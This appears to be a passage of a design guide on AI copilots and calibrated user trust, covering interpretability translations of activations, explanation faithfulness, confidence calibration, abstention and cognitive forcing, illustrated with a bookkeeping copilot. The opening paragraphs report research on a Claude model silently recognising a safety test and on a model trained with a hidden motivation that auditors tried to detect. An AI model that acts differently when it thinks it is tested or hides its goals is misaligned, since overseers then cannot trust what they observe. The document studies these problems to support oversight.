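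The tool can detect things that a model doesn't write down. In one safety test, a Claude model had opportunities to do damage, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The translated activations showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognised the situation as a test, though it never wrote this.

Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and had automated auditors try to find it. Auditors with the tool failed in most attempts, but they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

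The translations can be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, though they found that the explanations became more informative during training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an attempt to break the method using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers first taught the translator to give false descriptions of what the model was reading, then trained it in the usual way. This training rewards the translator for capturing the variation in the activations, and it captured 68%, compared with 70% for a normal translator. But 99.3% of its statements about the text were still wrong.

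The false descriptions used in the first step still quoted the end of the text correctly in almost every case, and the researchers suggest that a few correct details like these may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even the normal translator got only 7.6% of its statements right, down from 21% before the final stage of training. Anthropic's version for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, but while 64% of its claims about the general theme were correct, only 24% of its claims about details were.

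So a translated activation is another explanation that someone has to test. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many translations and try to confirm them by other methods. In the December update, Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. Translations also take a lot of computation, since the tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. For now, they are better suited to helping developers investigate why a copilot keeps getting foreign invoices wrong than to providing a line of explanation beside each invoice.

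Other researchers are trying to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, then train a classifier on these descriptions to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

The web application ELIA comes closer to something a user could read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes how a language model writes plain-language explanations of the charts from three kinds of interpretability analysis. The software then splits each explanation into separate claims, checks them against the data behind the chart and marks each one as verified or contradicted. It verified between 87% and 92% of claims about which words had influenced an answer.

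A sentence that passes the check matches the chart, but the chart may still misrepresent the model. The model that wrote the explanation also checks its vaguer claims, although fixed rules limit what it can approve.

In a trial with 18 computer science students, even novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations helped novices, but the trial had no comparison group without explanations, and the questions may just have been easy. The method of marking claims one by one is still worth copying.

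### Whether a checkable explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld are right that an unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision if the user verifies the answer. But people skip many checks, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead them about which ones to skip. The copilot that followed her note seemed to have reached her answer independently. On awkward invoices, she is right 70% of the time and the copilot 80%. If there are two possible categories and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 56 invoices out of 100 and both wrong on six. The answer they agree on is therefore right about 90% of the time, and she could reasonably file the invoice without checking it. But if the copilot is only repeating her guess, the answer they agree on is right 70% of the time.

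Checking the register entry wouldn't reveal the problem, because the entry is accurate. She would have to know that her note had determined the answer.

Unfaithful explanations can also teach her the wrong lesson about when to rely on the copilot. After a month of reading about register entries, she may conclude that it is reliable whenever a firm is registered at the address. If it was actually following her notes, that rule will fail on the first invoice where her guess is wrong. An unfaithful explanation that the user can check is therefore acceptable for a one-off question, but a poor choice for a copilot used every day.

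### What to put on the screen

Designers can't yet guarantee that a language model's explanation is faithful, but they can label it accurately. "Reasons for the business category" is a more accurate heading than "Why I chose this category" because it presents the explanation as an argument the bookkeeper can judge on its merits, not as an account of what happened inside the model. Nobody seems to have tested whether users notice the difference, but using the more accurate heading takes no extra work.

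The software can keep its own record of what the copilot did. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue for building traceability into agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An early mistake can spread through the later steps, and the agent's reasoning is largely hidden. They name verifiable logs as one of the safeguards such systems will need.

For the boiler invoice, the log might show that the copilot read the invoice and her note, found one firm in the company register and never looked up who lives upstairs. The program that runs the model should write this log, because a model asked to list its own actions might leave some out or invent others.

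Each factual claim in the argument should link to something she can inspect, such as the line in the register that names the firm. The software can check the claims first, as ELIA does, and mark any it can't match to a source. If "The flat upstairs is empty" is the model's guess, she should be able to see that nothing supports it.

A log can show that the copilot read her note, but not whether the note changed the answer. The software can check this by running the hint test on her current invoice, having the copilot categorize it several times without the note. This takes more compute, so it makes sense mainly for large invoices or ones where her note and the proposal agree. If the copilot usually answers "household" without the note, she should see that before she files the invoice.

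## Showing how certain the copilot is

The bookkeeper's software can also use repeated answers to show how sure the copilot is. If the copilot categorizes the boiler invoice ten times and answers "business" nine times, the screen could show "90%" beside the proposal. The bookkeeper would probably take that to mean the proposal has a nine in ten chance of being right. That reading is justified only if about 90% of the proposals marked "90%" have turned out to be right.

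### Calibrated confidence

A copilot's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the copilot is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, who can have it even when the copilot's confidence is badly calibrated. For example, a bookkeeper can have calibrated trust if she has learned that her copilot is right about 80% of the time when it shows 98% confidence.

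Trust can also change with the stakes, even when an answer is equally likely to be right. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people about false answers from ChatGPT. One participant trusted it completely when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

Suppose the copilot gives one of three confidence levels for each of the 100 awkward invoices, and gets 80 of them right.

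| Stated confidence | Invoices | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points too high |
| 75% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 10 points too low |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points too high |

The average gap weights each row by its share of the invoices:

average gap = 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 points

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. It ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one row can't cancel underconfidence in another.

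A small gap alone doesn't make a signal useful. If the copilot printed "80%" beside every invoice, the gap would be zero, but the bookkeeper couldn't tell which proposals to doubt. She is right 70% of the time on her own, so she would accept everything and make 80 correct decisions. With the three levels, she can accept the top two and decide the 20 invoices at 60% herself, getting 14 of those right and 85 right in total. An overall accuracy figure can help her decide whether to use the copilot, but she needs a signal that varies from case to case to decide when to overrule it.

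Two other measures capture this difference. The AUC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the constant "80%" and 0.74 for the table. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the table scores 0.14 against 0.16 for the constant, despite its worse calibration.

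### Where the signal comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Software can read the probability of the answer "business", or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true". This takes little computation, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that training a model to behave as people want can make its token probabilities less well calibrated.

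Repeating the question to gauge certainty works with any model, though it uses more compute. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), combining several attempts gave a better signal of uncertainty in most settings than asking the model once to state its confidence. But a model can be consistently wrong, as Gemma-3-27B was about the randomNum function, and asking it again then mostly confirms the error.

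The easiest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Models often overstate their confidence, and changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix this. Hedging phrases such as "probably" are even harder to turn into accurate probabilities.

Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods can change with the calibration measure, even for the same answers.

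Training can make a model's reported confidence more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines repeated answers with stated confidence. Extra training reduced the method's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. A gap of 18 points is still large for a professional who relies on the confidence figure.

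### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

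The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so these results don't isolate calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports confidence and accuracy separately for six models that each answered 102 questions about charts and tables.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
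| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Four of the six models were underconfident on this fairly easy quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but Gemini was wrong five times as often. Gemini had been among the best in ConfidenceBench, so designers can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will be on another. They need to measure calibration on their own cases, and again after each model update.

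These averages also don't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. Sánchez tested the same models, with GLM-5.3 in place of Grok-4.6, on the harder task of finding facts buried in a folder of financial documents. On the questions that needed the most steps, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez describes the models as equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

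### What people do with the signal

People respond to a confidence signal, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Some also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as "8 times out of 10".

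Those participants chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when it was below 60%. Their final accuracy didn't improve. On average, they were right 65% of the time alone, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, so they wouldn't have gained by overruling it at any of them. In a follow-up with nine people, explanations based on input features had no detectable effect.

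Most language models show users only fluent text, which conveys little of this signal. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared token probabilities from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o with the judgements of 301 people who read the models' explanations. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' judgements reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

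Longer explanations made this worse. Across the three models, readers were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Adding a paragraph of reasons to a doubtful answer may therefore cancel the effect of saying that it's doubtful.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in their explanations. When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's token probability, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. The readers still didn't answer more questions correctly, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Experts might benefit more from the same phrases.

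### The effect of "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested phrases of doubt on 404 people who answered eight yes/no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some, half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The software added these phrases at random, whether or not the answer was right.

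People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw its answers without any doubt. Those who saw doubt phrased impersonally got 67.9% right, which wasn't significantly different from either group. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%. The table shows how often the two groups that saw doubt answered correctly.

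| Wording of the doubt | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Expressing doubt helped people reject wrong answers, but also made them reject some right ones. With first-person phrases, people lost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. On these figures, expressing doubt helps overall only if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a copilot that is usually right shouldn't hedge every answer.

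The first-person group was also warier of wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. They got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt expressed. Seeing doubt often may have made them more careful in general, and they were less willing to use the system again.

Later studies found smaller benefits. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested an adapted version of this design with 192 people, but showed uncertainty as numbers and colours. A bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. No version improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately used realistic estimates, which are often overconfident even for wrong answers, so the display may have conveyed little useful information.

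The largest experiment, in *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, so even a label such as "30%" did little to lower the ratings. The experiment recorded opinions of a single answer, not decisions, so it can't show whether people would have checked it.

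Evidence about professionals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 53 of which concern explanations or uncertainty. In 38 of those, features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. The review groups confidence scores with explanations, so it doesn't show how a confidence score alone affects clinicians.

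### Numbers or phrases

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A bookkeeper who read "85%" that way would not check the answer, even though the number was meant to prompt a check.

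Users can understand a confidence phrase without doing arithmetic, but small changes in wording can have a large effect on how much they rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact difference is uncertain. A copilot whose wording varies from answer to answer could still suggest a difference in confidence where there is none.

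The designer can avoid both problems by using a few fixed phrases, each tied to a measured record. With "Fairly sure: right on about 85 of 100 similar invoices," the bookkeeper can see what the number counts. The software should calculate that number from past outcomes rather than use the copilot's stated confidence, which was only 75% for that group in the earlier table.

### The whole answer or each claim

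A single confidence figure for a whole answer can hide which fact she should check. But labeling each fact separately could make the proposal look safer than it is. If the business category depends on five facts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

More detail about uncertainty can also discourage checking. Villavicencio and colleagues showed some participants a separate uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning. These participants opened a source on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, without improving accuracy.

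The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the format may not explain all of these differences. Word-level highlighting can also mislead, because a model can assign similar probabilities to two synonyms while assigning a high probability to the fact they express. For the boiler invoice, the designer could show the overall record and mark only the claim most likely to change the category.

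### When the copilot should abstain

Sometimes the copilot should abstain and make no proposal. In the earlier table, it is right on 45% of the invoices where it states 60% confidence, while the bookkeeper, working alone, is right on 70% of them. Showing her those proposals with a warning may not be enough, because people tend to move towards a suggestion once they have seen it, as the pathology experts did. If the copilot withholds them, its accuracy rises from 80% on all the invoices to 89% on the remaining 80, and she can still reach 85 correct decisions in total.

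A copilot can abstain too often as well. If the designer also withheld the proposals at 75%, accuracy on the remaining 60 would rise only to 90%. The user's total of correct decisions would fall to 82, because her own judgement would replace proposals that are right 85% of the time. Warren and colleagues favour cautious confidence signals because people lose more trust after a confident error, but here too much caution would leave her with three fewer correct decisions and twice as many invoices to decide.

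Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, many refusals were responses to questions about the exact words of a book, and most of those concerned copyright. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. The designer should therefore have the software determine when to abstain, based on the copilot's measured record, rather than leave that decision to the model.

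For the boiler invoice, the copilot could write "No category proposed. A firm is registered at this address, but the boiler may heat the flat upstairs. Ask the customer whether it heats the firm's premises or the flat." This would give the bookkeeper a starting point, which a blank field would not.

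## Choosing when the user sees the advice and what they do first

When the copilot has a category to propose, the designer has to decide whether the bookkeeper sees it before or after she reads the invoice. If "business" is on the screen when she opens the boiler invoice, she will tend to look for facts that fit, find the firm's name and stop. If she reads the invoice first, she may remember that someone lives upstairs.

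This is the same anchoring effect that moved the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues about halfway towards the AI's estimates. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) recruited 312 people to estimate a quantity. Some saw a number before the relevant information and others saw it afterwards. Showing the number later weakened the anchoring but didn't remove it. On average, estimates ended up 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. If the number were 40 and the true value 80, the estimates would be about 60 and 67.

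Her own first answer can anchor her too. Once she has settled on "household", she may defend it against a correct proposal, even if the copilot is right more often than she is. So asking her to answer first can replace over-reliance with under-reliance, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether she or the copilot is more accurate.

### Ways to order the work

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think for themselves before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to act on a first impression. The first row below shows the usual design, and the other rows show designs meant to make the bookkeeper think first.

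| Design | What happens with the boiler invoice |
|---|---|
| Advice first | The copilot shows "business" with its reason, and she accepts or changes it |
| Commit first | She picks a category, then sees the copilot's and can change hers |
| Advice on request | She sees only the invoice until she clicks for the proposal |
| Delay | The proposal appears after 30 seconds |
| Partial explanation | The copilot shows "business" and the register entry, and she works out which rule connects them |
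| Evidence for and against | She suggests "household", and the copilot lists what supports and what contradicts it |

In the last design, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the copilot makes no recommendation. Miller argues that people decide by weighing several hypotheses, so a tool that gives them one answer to accept or reject interrupts the process it should support.

### What forcing achieved with dieters' meals

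In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows their results for the first step, picking the ingredient.

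| | Correct, all meals | Correct, AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced to think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on those meals they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It didn't raise overall accuracy. The figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled the gain on the others. At these rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the copilot is wrong more than about one time in five. If the copilot were right 95% of the time and people reacted the same way, forcing would lead to about four fewer correct answers in 100. That could still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

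The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to a click.

This experiment offers limited evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, although researchers often cite it for that finding. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. The rest of the evidence is a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That would also happen if trusting people follow advice more.

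Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit varied with participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier first step, the two groups gained about the same amount. The experiment provides little evidence about people who aren't trying, because the researchers excluded 49 recruits who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

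### Committing first

Studies that isolate the effect of having users answer before they see the AI's advice have produced conflicting results. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had answered first, which is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was wrong.

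Their own experiment found the opposite. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student-support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly (73%), close to the 70% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than those who saw it immediately. Explanations raised reported trust only in the groups that answered first, so designers can't assume that an explanation tested in one workflow will have the same effect in the other.

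One possible reason is that people had little reason to stand by a first guess about a stranger's exam record. They had a table of figures and never learned whether they had been right, so the AI may have seemed better informed when it disagreed with them. A radiologist who has found a shadow on a scan, by contrast, has specific evidence for their judgment. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, people's final answers were about equally accurate in either order.

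### Doctors before and after the AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison with professionals. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. A specially instructed version of GPT-4 either gave its diagnoses and next steps first, or read the doctor's answers and then gave a second opinion. It could also list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

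Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient's care, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also spent slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688 for the second-opinion group. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised the second-opinion group's time to 723 seconds.

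This seems to favor showing the advice first. Anchoring does less harm when the advice is better than the person's own answer, and here the AI alone outscored the unaided doctors by 12 points.

A second explanation is that the AI's answers leaned towards the doctor's. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the cases where the AI went first. Instructing the model to disregard the doctor's answers didn't reliably prevent this. Doctors who went first therefore got a less independent opinion, and the trial can't separate that problem from the effect of order on the doctors themselves.

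A designer can avoid this without relying on instructions by having the software send the model only the case, store the model's answer, and reveal it once the doctor has committed to their own. Nobody in the trial used this version, but it may do better than the two that were tested.

The trial used written cases, and the doctors were volunteers who mostly liked AI already. It was designed to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, so it could have missed a smaller one.

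### Whether a late suggestion changes anything

Advice may not change doctors' minds if they have already settled on a diagnosis. The two hospital deployments described earlier, where clinicians stuck to their first judgement, support this concern. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) also supports it. Doctors in that study always gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

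In the clinical trial, a late suggestion often improved doctors' answers when there was something to correct. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were already perfect in 61 of the 146 cases before the second opinion. Of the other 85, 52 improved after it. Across all 146 cases, 36% improved, 8% got worse and more than half didn't change, but these figures include the cases that had no room to improve.

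The difference may be due to what the doctors saw with the AI's suggestion. Doctors in the trial saw their own diagnoses next to the AI's, with the evidence for and against each. The doctors who rejected so many correct diagnoses had seen only an answer and a confidence score. If a copilot gives its advice after the user has answered, it should probably address the user's answer rather than just give a different one.

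### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

A partial explanation leaves something out to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Each person saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial explanation.

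Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This makes sense when a complete explanation exposes the error, like the highlighted route that crossed a wall in the maze experiments. Showing only part of such a route may hide the mistake, and checking it takes more work. Designers who use partial explanations should therefore omit steps that users can supply from their own knowledge, such as the tax rule for an experienced bookkeeper, and keep every fact that could reveal an error. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more from the AI's explanations.

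Cognitive forcing can also take the form of a question. This suits copilots that propose a plan and then carry it out, because a long plan is easy to skim. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

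One group answered multiple-choice questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, and the what-if group accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. Participants rated the combination most helpful, although it didn't produce the best results.

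An adjusted analysis in the same paper ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy. It also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in that analysis. For now, Ghosh and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking questions helps at all. The bookkeeper's answer to "What does this category assume about who uses the boiler?" could at least change her decision.

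### Conversations and the user's own hypothesis

Letting users question the copilot might get them to think. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Everyone decided alone first, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

The first group got nothing more. The second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and the third got the same explanations through a scripted chat. In the fourth, the chat also steered participants towards the three facts they had named as most important to their decision. The fifth could ask anything in a GPT-4 chat.

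| Explanation | Switched when wrong at first and the AI was right | Kept their answer when right at first and the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

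Every kind of explanation made people give up more of their correct answers, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, so the people who chatted with GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those without explanations for no clear gain in accuracy. They were also less accurate than the other groups with explanations at identifying the facts that influenced the AI.

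He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't measure the illusion directly. The second measure is also rough, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten loans. The experiment does show that committing to an answer first gives weak protection. All these participants had written down an answer before they saw the AI's, and many still abandoned it after a convincing conversation.

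The fourth group was meant to test evaluative AI, and it did no better than the group with the ordinary chat. But its participants had already seen the AI's prediction. A bookkeeper who sees the prediction "business" and then discusses her reasons for "household" isn't weighing the two hypotheses on equal terms. Miller's proposal would withhold the prediction, so this result counts against a weaker version of it.

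### Adjusting the explanation to the user's trust

Making every user think through every decision wastes effort when the user is already careful. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to intervene only when needed. Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose one of four diagnoses based on a list of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

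The ratings predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. So the researchers had the AI add a short argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations cut inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and when trust was high, the counter-explanations cut it by 19% to 36%. Inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, counting only cases where the person and the AI had disagreed. The headline figure of 38% is the best of several results. A version with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results with laypeople, whose accuracy on disagreements rose from 58.4% to 67.8% when their trust was low or high.

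Showing the same explanations in every round worked less well. Doctors' accuracy even fell when they saw supporting explanations every time. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that people tune out a message they see all the time.

These results call for caution, partly because each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. People who got a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may explain part of the effect. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low didn't help, and the message was false because the software was doing nothing. The interventions could also change who had low or high trust in later rounds, which makes the groups harder to compare at those points.

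The larger difficulty is knowing how much someone trusts the copilot. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the history of the interaction, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. Asking users after every case would irritate them. Also, in most jobs nobody tells the user straight away whether the advice was right.

Low trust may also be deserved. If the copilot handles foreign invoices badly, a bookkeeper is right to distrust it on them, and a persuasive explanation would make her worse off. The copilot's measured record seems a better basis than her trust for deciding when to show the argument against a proposal. The software can show that argument whenever the copilot has done badly on similar cases, without asking her anything.

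### Routine, urgent and high-stakes cases

For routine cases, the designer should show the advice immediately with a short reason. A 30-second delay per scan would add 40 minutes to a radiologist's list of 80, and when the copilot is nearly always right, forcing would probably also lower accuracy. The software can reserve the forcing step for types of cases where the copilot's record is poor. In experiments for a Munich thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people relied too much on AI particularly when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. This is a reason to use forcing on hard cases and to keep it after the first week. But most of the experiments above took an hour or less, so they can't show whether people would still read the question after six months or just click through it.

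In urgent cases, users have no time to form their own answer before seeing the advice. A pilot with an engine-fire warning needs to see the proposed action and the most informative other indicator at once. But time pressure strengthened anchoring among the pathology experts, so a wrong proposal can do the most damage when the user is rushed. Designers therefore need to make crews practise judging for themselves during training, with warnings that are sometimes false.

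When the stakes are high and there are a few minutes to spare, the professional and the copilot should usually work out their answers separately, and the professional should answer before seeing the copilot's. If the two agree, that is some evidence that the answer is right, because neither copied the other. If they disagree, the copilot should show the evidence for both answers. For example, a general practitioner looking at a mole could write "harmless" before the copilot shows "possible melanoma". The copilot would then show that the mole has reportedly grown, but that there is no earlier photograph to confirm it.

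The exception is a user who is much less accurate than the copilot, as a doctor may be outside her own field. Her first answer adds little, and she could harm the patient by defending it. She is probably better off seeing the advice first and using her time to look for evidence that would prove it wrong.

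## Testing whether trust is calibrated, before and after release

Designers need to test the design on their own users. They can't be certain from other people's experiments when to show the advice or how to explain it, because the results depend on how good the users are, how good the copilot is and where each makes mistakes. Ratings and average accuracy are the easiest results to collect, but both can favour the wrong design.

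### What ratings and averages hide

Shu and colleagues studied how people tell AI writing from human writing, and trained a language model to write explanations that people like. Participants preferred the new explanations to ordinary ones 62.2% of the time. But readers who used them judged only 54.0% of the texts correctly, compared with 50.2% for readers who had no explanation. Length may explain part of the appeal, since people chose the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when the two differed by more than 50 words.

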